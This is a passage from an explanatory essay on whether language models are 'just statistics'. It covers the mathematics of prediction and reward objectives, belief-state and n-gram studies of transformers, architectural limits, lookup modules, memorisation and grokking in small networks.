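Such a network might implement symbols and rules, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. Millière and Buckner describe another possibility, in which the network combines parts systematically, but the parts are continuous patterns of activity that don't behave like separate symbols. It would then neither fit the classical theory nor be a store of associations between words. Millière and Buckner add that behavioural evidence alone cannot show which of the two possibilities is correct.

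## Mathematical results: what a prediction objective fixes and leaves open

Parts of the dispute over "just statistics" have mathematical answers. For a given source of text, one can prove which outputs score best on next-token prediction and that very different procedures produce those outputs.

### Every source of text has next-token probabilities

As a formula, the product that gives the probability of a whole text is:

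p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any source of text, not only for language models. Suppose somebody writes "the cat sat" half the time, and "the cat ran" and "the dog ran" a quarter of the time each. Then "the" comes first with probability 1, "cat" follows it with probability 3/4, and "sat" follows "the cat" with probability 2/3. Multiplying the three gives 1/2, the probability of the whole sentence. These next-token probabilities exist even if the writer chose the whole sentence in advance without considering how likely any single word was.

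As *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes, every probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, with an extra token to mark where a text ends. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) treats even human writing as coming from an unknown "human language model". A theorem prover that always prints the same proof of a given theorem also has next-token probabilities, each of them 0 or 1. So knowing that a system gives a probability to each possible next token doesn't rule out any procedure it might be using.

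Generating text one token at a time doesn't rule out much either. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* using Lag systems, an old and very simple model of computation. A Lag system is a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols of a string, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Any language model that has a limited context window and makes no random choices is equivalent to such a list, with one rule for every possible context. Schuurmans and colleagues built a list of 2,027 rules that imitates a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. They then wrote a prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

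The result depends on extending the usual generation loop so that the text can outgrow the context window, and it doesn't show what Gemini does when it answers an ordinary question. But it does show that a machine can look up one stored rule at each step and still, over many steps, carry out any computation, so "it only looks things up" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

Next-token probabilities always exist, but they can be very hard to compute, as Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. For example, each entry in a puzzle book might be a logical formula, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", followed by true-or-false values that make the formula true. An author can produce entries easily by picking the values first and then writing a formula to fit them. A predictor is given the formula first, so it has to solve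 the puzzle to continue the entry correctly. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all long formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Under a standard version of that assumption, Lin and colleagues proved that some texts are easy to check but impossible to predict for any model of reasonable size that does a limited amount of work per token. More training data doesn't help. A table of precomputed answers would, but it would be impossibly large. This result limits fast left-to-right prediction, but it isn't evidence that a model uses a statistical procedure, because a theorem prover that had to write the answer under the same limits on time and size would also fail.

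### What the penalty measures

In pretraining, the penalty for a token is the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2 and 3 bits for one given probability 1/8.

Call the source's probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. The average penalty, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

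Σ p(x) log₂ (1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the source is. No model can reduce it. The second term is the divergence of the model from the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the source's for every text the source can produce.

Suppose "Yesterday, the weather" continues with "was" three times in four and with "turned" otherwise. The entropy of the next word is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word probability 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit, so its divergence is 0.19 bits. Giving "was" probability 3/4 and "turned" 1/4 reduces the divergence to zero, but no model can reduce the average loss below 0.81 bits.

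The objective therefore fixes the best output for every context that occurs, which is the source's own probabilities. In that sense, an ideal pretrained model does compute a statistical function. But the formula contains only p and q, not the steps that lead to q, so two networks with the same outputs get the same penalty whatever happens inside them. The objective also weights errors by how often the text occurs, so errors on text that never occurs add no penalty.

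### A table and a sum with the same score

A small example shows both gaps. Each line of a training text consists of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first two are whole numbers from 0 to 58, chosen at random with equal probability. The third is their sum modulo 59, which is the ordinary sum, minus 59 if that sum is 59 or more. A line might read "40 30 11".

The best any model can do on *a* or *b* is to give each number probability 1/59, for a penalty of log₂ 59 = 5.88 bits per token. The third token follows from the first two, so its best penalty is 0. One program can achieve these scores by looking up the answer in a table of all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. Another adds the two numbers and subtracts 59 when necessary. A third might start at *a* on a dial with 59 positions and move forward *b* places. All three give the same output for every line, so no amount of text from this source could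 distinguish them. Experiments are needed to find out which method a trained network uses for such sums.

Suppose that a fifth of the pairs, about 696 of them, were missing from the training text. The table and the adding rule both still score 0 on every third token in that text. The adding rule also gets every missing pair right, but the table has no entries for those pairs, so a program that relies on it has to guess and is right one time in 59, or 1.7 per cent.

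If the missing pairs appear in a later test at their normal rate, the table's average penalty on the third token rises to about 1.18 bits, while the adding rule's stays at 0. So a low penalty on text that developers kept out of training is good evidence against pure memorisation of the training lines. But it isn't evidence for adding over moving round a dial, because both methods still get the same penalty. If the source never produces the missing pairs, even a test of unlimited length can't distinguish the table from the rule.

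### Prompts that never occur

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed this with a transformer trained on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so its probability under the source is zero.

A next-token probability is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text without it. If the text without it has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Mathematicians can choose a value by convention. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), for instance, stipulates that such a text ends immediately. A trained network will still output next-token probabilities for such a text, but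 any others would score equally well on the objective.

Reizinger and colleagues gave their network prompts of this kind and checked whether it still obeyed the first rule. It evened up the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained network never did. They also trained two more networks with an extra term in the objective, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three networks reached the same minimal loss on test text but followed the rule at very different rates. Something besides the loss must therefore explain the 43.7 per cent. Researchers call it inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others.

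Very rare prompts raise nearly the same problem as prompts with a probability of exactly zero, so the problem remains even if hardly any prompt in ordinary language has zero probability. If a kind of prompt accounts for one token in a million, and a model does 10 bits worse on it than it could, the average penalty rises by only 0.00001 bits. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this sort about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from a source that has this ability and constructed models that lack it on sufficiently long prompts, even though the models' divergence from the source can be made arbitrarily small.

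The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would ever produce one. The 43.7 per cent suggests that training has tendencies that the objective does not determine, and in this case they were fairly sensible. Inferring how a model behaves on strange prompts therefore requires a theory of those tendencies as well as the objective.

### What accurate prediction requires inside a network

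The objective constrains the inside of a network in one way. A network can't predict well without using whatever information in the earlier tokens bears on the later ones. Ku and colleagues express this using sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to the prediction.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, turned the idea into a testable claim about transformers. Their simplest example is a source that repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1, and a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The position in the cycle is hidden, and a reader who joins midway has to infer it from the digits. The reader's belief state is the list of probabilities for the possible positions. ("Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind.)

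At the start, each position has probability 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that came up 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the cycle is about to restart. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the reader knows that 0 and then 1 will follow.

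In general, the new probability of a hidden state *j* is proportional to Σᵢ η(i) × T(i, j), where η(i) is the old probability of state *i*, and T(i, j) is the probability that the source moves from *i* to *j* while printing the token just seen.

Belief states can differ even when the predictions for the next token are the same. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and probably 1 in the second. A predictor that carries a memory forward from token to token must distinguish the two cases to predict well one step later. The theorem behind this claim is about such predictors. A transformer can look back at the whole text each time, so Shai and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis to test for transformers.

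"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" trained small transformers on sources with hidden states, then used linear regression to estimate the belief state from the networks' internal activity. For one source, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the activity. Another source repeatedly prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information about later tokens, even though it was trained only to predict the next one.

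This is a striking success for the theory, though the sources had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues found the belief states in the network but didn't test whether it updates them by anything like the rule above. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly, even though linear regression can't recover the belief states from it. So perfect prediction requires the information in the belief states, but a network doesn't have to store it in a form that linear regression can recover.

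Training can also favour one way of storing information over another when both allow equally good predictions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A network could represent all their joint possibilities in 242 dimensions or track each process separately in 10, and predict perfectly either way. The trained networks used about 10, even the larger ones with ample room for 242. When the processes were linked so that tracking them separately made predictions worse, the networks still began by tracking them separately and gradually added dimensions.

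In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models also track belief states. They gave six openly available models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues stress that one can't infer the mechanism from this accuracy, because a shortcut based on recent letters could achieve it without computing a belief state.

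Balcells and colleagues therefore used regression to recover the belief states from the model's internal activity, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. They also replaced the activity for the actual belief state with the activity for a different one. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief state, whereas inserting a random one had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than regression alone, but a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and they concede that this component alone could have produced the shift.

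Ordinary text is messier than strings of letters. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write normal-looking documents while steering it, at each token, towards one of eight hidden features. The active feature changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents. Regression on the transformer's activity identified the active feature 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the source. The fit to the ideal belief state was moderate, with an R² of 0.49. A comparison network trained on documents whose features jumped at random reached 0.41 on the same test, so most of the fit came from detecting each feature's traces in the text and a little from learning the order of the ring.

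Like the prediction objective, belief states leave open how a network handles text that never occurs. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that analyzing the ideal predictor doesn't show how a network will treat sequences missing from its training. The paper's hypothesis about such sequences relies on features of the architecture.

### Limits that come from the architecture

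The architecture also explains some failures that people attribute to statistics. A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. A longer text adds work within each layer but adds no layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same. This is a handicap in a task such as following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps, which people do by updating the ball's position after each swap.

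*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems about such limits, most of which compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Following the cups through arbitrarily many swaps is outside TC⁰ if a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true.

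The limit loosens when a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which is known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down where the ball is after every swap and then read that back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. With later results added, the picture for an input of *n* tokens is roughly this:

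| Tokens written before the answer | What a suitable transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Follow any process with a fixed, finite number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

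According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), increasing the number of layers in proportion to log *n* probably also takes a transformer beyond TC⁰, although adding that many written steps would not. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that even a small increase in the number of written steps strictly enlarges the set of problems that transformers can solve.

These theorems concern whether there are weights that work for inputs of every length, and some of them slightly idealise the architecture. Training may fail to find such weights even if they exist. A model with many layers may also handle all the short inputs it is given, even if a theorem limits what it can do with long ones.

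The proofs don't depend on the training objective. A transformer with the same design would face the same limits if engineers had trained it to play chess or set its weights by hand. A recurrent network, which updates a memory after each token, could follow the cups, and engineers can train one on the same next-token objective. A transformer loses track of the ball because it performs too few successive steps, not because it is "only statistics", and writing out more steps can fix the problem.

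### What reward training changes

In pretraining, the best output is the source's own probability. Training on rewards has a different optimum. In a common form of it, the model earns a reward *r* for each answer but pays a penalty for moving away from the pretrained, or base, model. A number β sets the strength of that penalty, and training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

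*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible probability for an answer *x*:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the answer, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof, which rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence of the model from π*. The first term is the same for every model, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the model matches π* exactly. Physicists have long known this type of formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

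Suppose that people usually get a certain question wrong, and the base model gives the common mistake probability 0.6 and the correct answer 0.4. The reward is 0 for the mistake and 1 for the correct answer, and β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.5. The mistake's weight is 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.6, and the correct answer's is 0.4 × exp(2) = 2.96. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83. The 0.83 is no longer an estimate of how often people write the correct answer. That probability would be above 0.999 with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1) and 0.45, still close to the frequency in the text, with a stronger one (β = 5).

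*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. But what the output estimates depends on the source of the reward. If raters like confident answers, a reward based on their preferences will make confident answers more probable, right or wrong, while a reliable check makes only correct answers more probable.

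Unlike the base model, π* does not estimate what people would write next, but someone could still defend calling it "statistical" because probability theory describes it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) fairly describes π* as the outcome of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. An actual training run may well stop short of π* and stay closer to the base model.

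The chain rule applies to π* as well, so the best next-token probability also depends on the rewards that later tokens lead to. Suppose a solution can open with either of two words. The base model gives the first word probability 0.6, but only 10 per cent of its solutions that open that way are right. It gives the second word 0.4, and half of those solutions are right. With the same rewards and β = 0.5, the best probabilities for the opening word are 0.37 and 0.63. A network that matches them gives a higher probability to the opening that the base model uses less, because that opening more often leads to a right solution many tokens later. The formula leaves open how a network would do this. It might work ahead to a solution before writing the first word, or it might have stored, during training, which openings tended to earn rewards.

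## Counting studies: how far word-sequence frequencies reproduce a model's output

"It's just statistics" is a testable claim about how a language model works if it means that the model looks up how often token sequences occurred in its training text. Researchers can count those sequences and compare predictions based on the counts with the model's. In very small networks, and in some parts of larger ones, they can also check whether the weights encode these frequencies.

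### What a table of counts covers

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a token *w* after a context *h* with a single division:

P(w | h) = count(h followed by w) / count(h)

Suppose the whole training text is "The dog slept. The dog barked. The dog slept. The cat slept." "The dog" occurs three times and "slept" follows it twice, so "slept" gets probability 2/3. "A dog" never occurs, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for that context. The usual remedy, called backoff, is to ignore the earliest token and count again. "Dog" alone occurs three times and "slept" follows it twice, so the probability is again 2/3.

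With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible contexts of three tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes what was then the largest n-gram model, built from 5 trillion tokens of text. Even if no three-token sequence repeated, that text could contain only 4 per cent of the possible ones. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but exact matches for sensible writing are also short. Liu and colleagues took documents that were not in a training text of 360 billion tokens and measured, at each position, the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in the training text. The median length was six tokens. A program that only looks up exact sequences therefore has to ignore nearly all of a long document.

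Older n-gram models also used only short contexts, because longer tables were too big to store. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting every position in the text by what comes after it. This puts all occurrences of a sequence next to each other, so a computer can count them in milliseconds without a ready-made table. Their model uses the longest match it can find. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half at 47 per cent of positions in new human writing, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to four tokens of context. Where the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was over 75 per cent. The model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at predicting which name should come next.

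So counting on a huge scale predicts a good deal of human text, but this doesn't show that neural networks predict text by counting. One of Liu and colleagues' results suggests that they don't do it by looking up the longest match. GPT-J, a network with about 6 billion weights, was trained on the same text that Liu and colleagues had indexed. Mixing its probabilities with those from the longest match cut the average penalty on new text from 2.64 to 2.52 bits per token. If GPT-J had already been looking up the longest match, adding the same look-up would not have improved its predictions. The mixture was less successful at writing text, because the longest match sometimes led to a completely irrelevant token, after which the text digressed.

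### Nguyen's rules

A network might instead use counts more flexibly, ignoring some of the recent tokens and keeping others. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how well such rules match a transformer's predictions. The main experiments used a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen also trained a transformer with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia.

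Each rule does one of three things with every token in the context: it keeps the token, drops it, or averages over it by allowing any token in that place. Suppose the context is "the tired dog" and the training text contains these counts:

| Treatment of the context | Sequence to search for | Times found | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three tokens | "the tired dog" | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
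| Average over "tired" | "the", any token, "dog" | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Drop "tired" | "the dog" | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Drop "the" and "tired" | "dog" | 400 | 60 | 0.15 |

Averaging and dropping give different answers because "the dog" and "the brown dog" occur in different places. Averaging crudely allows for the possibility that it doesn't matter which adjective comes before "dog".

With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred rules of this kind. For each prediction on new text, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token. The top tokens matched for 79 per cent of predictions on TinyStories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia. In one story, the text reads "Roxy loved to climb", but after "loved to" the transformer's top choice was "play". The closest rule, which uses sentences where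 any one token comes before "loved to", also gave "play".

These percentages measure agreement with the transformer, not accuracy in predicting the text. The TinyStories transformer's top choice matched the actual next token about 70 per cent of the time.

### What a 79 per cent match means

The main limitation is that Nguyen's method picks the best rule after seeing the transformer's answer. A wall of stopped clocks, all set to different times, always includes one that is nearly right, but only someone who already knows the time can say which. Results for smaller sets of rules show how much the choice matters:

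| Rules available | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules, with the closest picked for each prediction | 79% | 68% |
| Only rules that keep the last few tokens unchanged, with the closest picked for each prediction | 65% | 53% |
| A single backoff rule, fixed in advance | 57% | 44% |

The last row is the fairest test of the claim that the transformer looks up counts, because the backoff rule makes its predictions without using the transformer. The rule matches a little over half of the transformer's top choices on TinyStories and less than half on Wikipedia. Both rates are far above chance for a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but well below the headline figures.

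Nguyen calls the result descriptive rather than explanatory. A description finds some rule that fits a given prediction, whereas with an explanation one could say in advance which rule will fit and why. In Nguyen's terms, each prediction may have a simple form while the selection of the rule stays hidden. That selection could depend on grammar or on which character the story is about, and it is most of what one would want to know about the mechanism.

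Nguyen also saw that a large enough set of rules would match any model's top choices. One rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token probability 1, would produce perfect agreement without showing anything about the model. Nguyen therefore also ran a stricter test, which compared all the probabilities. On average, 27 per cent of the probability had to move between tokens to turn the closest rule's prediction into the transformer's on TinyStories, and 39 per cent on Wikipedia. Adding more kinds of rules brought the fit closer, so the high agreement isn't only an effect of having many rules to choose from. But even the closest rule is usually a rough approximation, and a perfect match still wouldn't show which method the transformer used.

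The remaining 21 and 32 per cent are just as hard to interpret. The transformer may have used tokens from more than seven places back, or a better way of combining counts, since Nguyen left out the more sophisticated n-gram methods. Some of the mismatches are probably noise. Nguyen trained the same network five times on the same text in different orders, and the rules fitted best where the five versions agreed, even for contexts that were rare in the training text. Other mismatches may come from a procedure that doesn't involve counting sequences. The percentages don't show how many mismatches have each cause.

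Nguyen also tracked the fit during training. Early on, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, while still getting closer to rules that use six or seven. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which the probabilities from small GPT-2 models first came to resemble the frequencies of single tokens, then those of longer and longer sequences. One would expect this pattern from a network that fills in a table of short sequences before a table of long ones, but also from a network that is learning some other method, because any method that makes good use of more context will look more like the long rules than the short ones.

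We also can't infer much from these results about the largest current models. The fit on TinyStories hardly changed between models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, but both are tiny by present standards. Nguyen thinks it is intuitively clear that the best models go well beyond such rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request. Nguyen speculates that similar rules might still apply to categories of words instead of individual tokens, which would be a looser and much more powerful kind of statistics.

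*What's in a Tree?* (2026) suggests that large language models come close to the true probabilities for short contexts. It compared many kinds of predictors on contexts of up to 32 tokens, and the large language models all converged on about the same penalty, which the paper takes as a strong sign that they are near the lowest penalty possible. If so, these models compute the same kind of function as an excellent n-gram model. But hardly any 32-token sequence in a new document has occurred before, so they can't have got those probabilities by dividing one stored count by another.

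*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) took another approach, testing five models on tasks designed so that following common patterns in ordinary text would often lead to a wrong answer. The models were given the rules of invented languages, without any examples, and asked for text that followed the rules. In the translation tasks, some models produced answers that matched the answer key exactly, although others did poorly. This is good evidence against looking up whole sequences, but weaker evidence against "statistics" in general, as Zimmerman and colleagues recognise, because everything in their experiment could count as pattern matching at a high enough level of abstraction.

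### Networks that do work like tables

The comparison with a table is almost exact for the smallest transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and at the end turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. The layers in between contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, examined a transformer with no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is approximate how often each possible next token follows it.

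The network is a compressed table of word pairs. A full table for 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries. If each vector has 500 numbers, the network approximates those entries with only 50 million weights. For this network, the claim that "it looks up how often one word follows another" is almost literally true.

A network whose single layer contains only attention heads can add patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. If "keep" appeared earlier, for example, "in" makes "mind" more likely to come next, and "at" makes "bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues showed that they could rewrite such a network as tables of these patterns. They compare the network to a compressed version of the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding the language.

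The compression explains some of the network's mistakes. An attention head stores the link between "keep" and "in" separately from the link between "keep" and "mind". A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. Counting three-token patterns wouldn't produce these errors, since people don't write "keep it at mind". So even a network that amounts to a table can depart from the frequencies in its training text, and the way it departs is evidence about how it stores those frequencies.

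In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the results of heads in the first. This allows induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They therefore work even for a made-up name that never appeared in the training text. Elhage and colleagues describe a two-layer model as much more like a computer program running an algorithm than a look-up table.

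Bigger transformers still contain word-pair statistics. *Bigram Subnetworks* identifies small sets of weights inside full language models that can produce predictions from word pairs on their own. These sets make up less than 0.2 per cent of the weights and lie mostly in the first layer. The remaining weights may do further counting or something else, and finding out requires looking inside large models.

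### Counting inside the prompt

Some attention heads calculate frequencies from the input text instead of the training text. Researchers study this with Markov chains, which are random sources where the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the last symbol or the last few. Each training sequence comes from a new chain with its own probabilities, so stored counts are of little use and the network has to estimate the probabilities from that sequence.

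*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that small transformers first used the frequency of single symbols in the prompt, then of pairs, then of triples, with long plateaus and sudden improvements in between. It calls the resulting circuits statistical induction heads. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a mathematical reason for the plateaus: near the solutions based on shorter sequences, small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement, so training slows down. *Attention with Markov* reports that transformers with two or more layers reliably learn to count pairs in the prompt, while those with one layer often get stuck on single symbols.

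A long context may have occurred only once in the prompt, and a plain count would then give whatever followed it a probability of 1. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can also use partial matches, giving each match a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. Suppose a two-token match has weight 100 and a one-token match has weight 10. The full two-token context has occurred once, followed by *c*. Ten other places match in one token, and *c* follows six of them and *d* the other four. The total for *c* is 100 + 60 = 160 and the total for *d* is 40, so *c* gets probability 0.8 instead of 1. Statisticians designed very similar methods for n-gram models decades ago. The transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained learned such a method without anyone programming it, and it predicted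 at least as well as the classical methods.

For these heads, "statistical procedure" is an accurate description at the algorithmic level. It is also a more specific claim than the slogan usually makes, and it could have turned out false. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) looked for signs of an alternative in a transformer trained on sequences from sources with hidden states, where the network might have inferred which state the source was in. One head instead attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, regardless of the hidden state. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, found belief states in transformers trained on other sources, and a pattern of attention in one network is fairly weak evidence that the network tracks no states at all.

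*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) proves that transformers can represent any n-gram model exactly, though training may not produce the weights to do so.

### Adding a real table to a network

Some engineers build look-up tables into transformers, which gives another way to find out how much of a transformer's work is look-up. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary transformer has no direct way to look anything up and has to simulate it, using several early layers to put together a familiar name from its tokens. Their module, Engram, uses the last few tokens to find a stored vector. These vectors are learned in training, whereas a classical n-gram table holds counts.

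Cheng and colleagues kept the total size and the amount of computation fixed and varied how much of the network's spare capacity went to the table. Predictions were best when the table got about 20 to 25 per cent and became worse when it got much more. If prediction were only a matter of looking up short sequences, giving the table more capacity should have kept improving the predictions. A larger model with the table also scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge than a comparable model without it, and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to the table freeing the early layers for other work.

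Engram is now part of a released model, listed among the components in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, gives 196 billion parameters for Engram's look-up table and 552 billion for the rest, so the table holds about a quarter of the total. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that a gate reduces the effect of a vector retrieved from the table when it conflicts with the wider context.

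In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) went further and gave transformers actual counts of sequences up to six tokens long, stored in a table of up to 797 gigabytes. For a model with a billion weights, this improved predictions by the same amount as 57 per cent more computing power would have. Feeding the counts into the first layer helped more than mixing them into the final probabilities, which suggests the network does something useful with the frequencies beyond passing them on.

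### When the statistic is a copy

A model could be purely statistical and still contain long passages word for word, though "only statistics" may suggest that it keeps averages and loses the individual texts. If a sequence of 20 tokens occurs only once in the training text, the token that follows it there has a frequency of one out of one. A program that follows this frequency will print that token, then the next one in the document, and may reproduce the whole passage. In Liu and colleagues' study of new human writing, the longest match had only one recorded continuation at more than half of all positions.

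Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of copying in text written by neural networks. They gave several models the first 50 tokens of a document and had them continue it with the most probable token each time. Larger models tended to produce somewhat longer matches with the indexed text, from which Liu and colleagues infer that larger models memorise more and are more likely to copy. The differences were small, and common phrases also produce matches, so the results are suggestive but don't measure how much any model has memorised.

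Nguyen tested how memorising affects the rest of what a network learns by training a transformer with 1.4 billion weights on ten passes through TinyStories. By the end, its predictions were still improving on the training stories but getting worse on new ones. When it was given only the last few tokens of a passage, its predictions had got worse even for the training stories. Nguyen interprets this as the network using its capacity to memorise whole contexts, at the expense of what it had learned about shorter sequences. Both kinds of learning could be called "statistics", even though one increased as the other declined in this network.

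## Experiments on small networks: equal performance, different procedures

When a network is small enough to analyze in detail, researchers can check both how well it performs and how it gets its answers. Many of these experiments use modular addition, where the training penalty is the same whether the network stores a table of sums or uses a rule for adding.

### From memorising to adding

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. They trained the main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which looks like memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, however, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

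The training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent while the method behind it changed. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds numbers by placing them on circles. This method produces waves with five particular frequencies in the network's scores for the possible answers. They removed those frequencies from the scores at earlier stages of training and measured how well the network still did on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes it kept improving without them, so it must have been getting its answers in some other way. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them harmed its performance more and more, because the network was moving from memorised answers to the circle method.

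Performance on the unseen sums stayed poor during that period too. The circle method had formed, but the memorised answers were still mixed in with it. The network did well on new sums only when training removed the memorised answers, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. So a network can fail on new problems even though it already contains a method that would solve them.

The switch depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circle method needs less total weight than memorising, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure never made the switch, and networks trained on a larger share of the sums became accurate on old and new sums at about the same time. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the memorising and generalising circuits as two families within one network, and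 hypothesises that no other family matters much for the weight decay penalty in this task.

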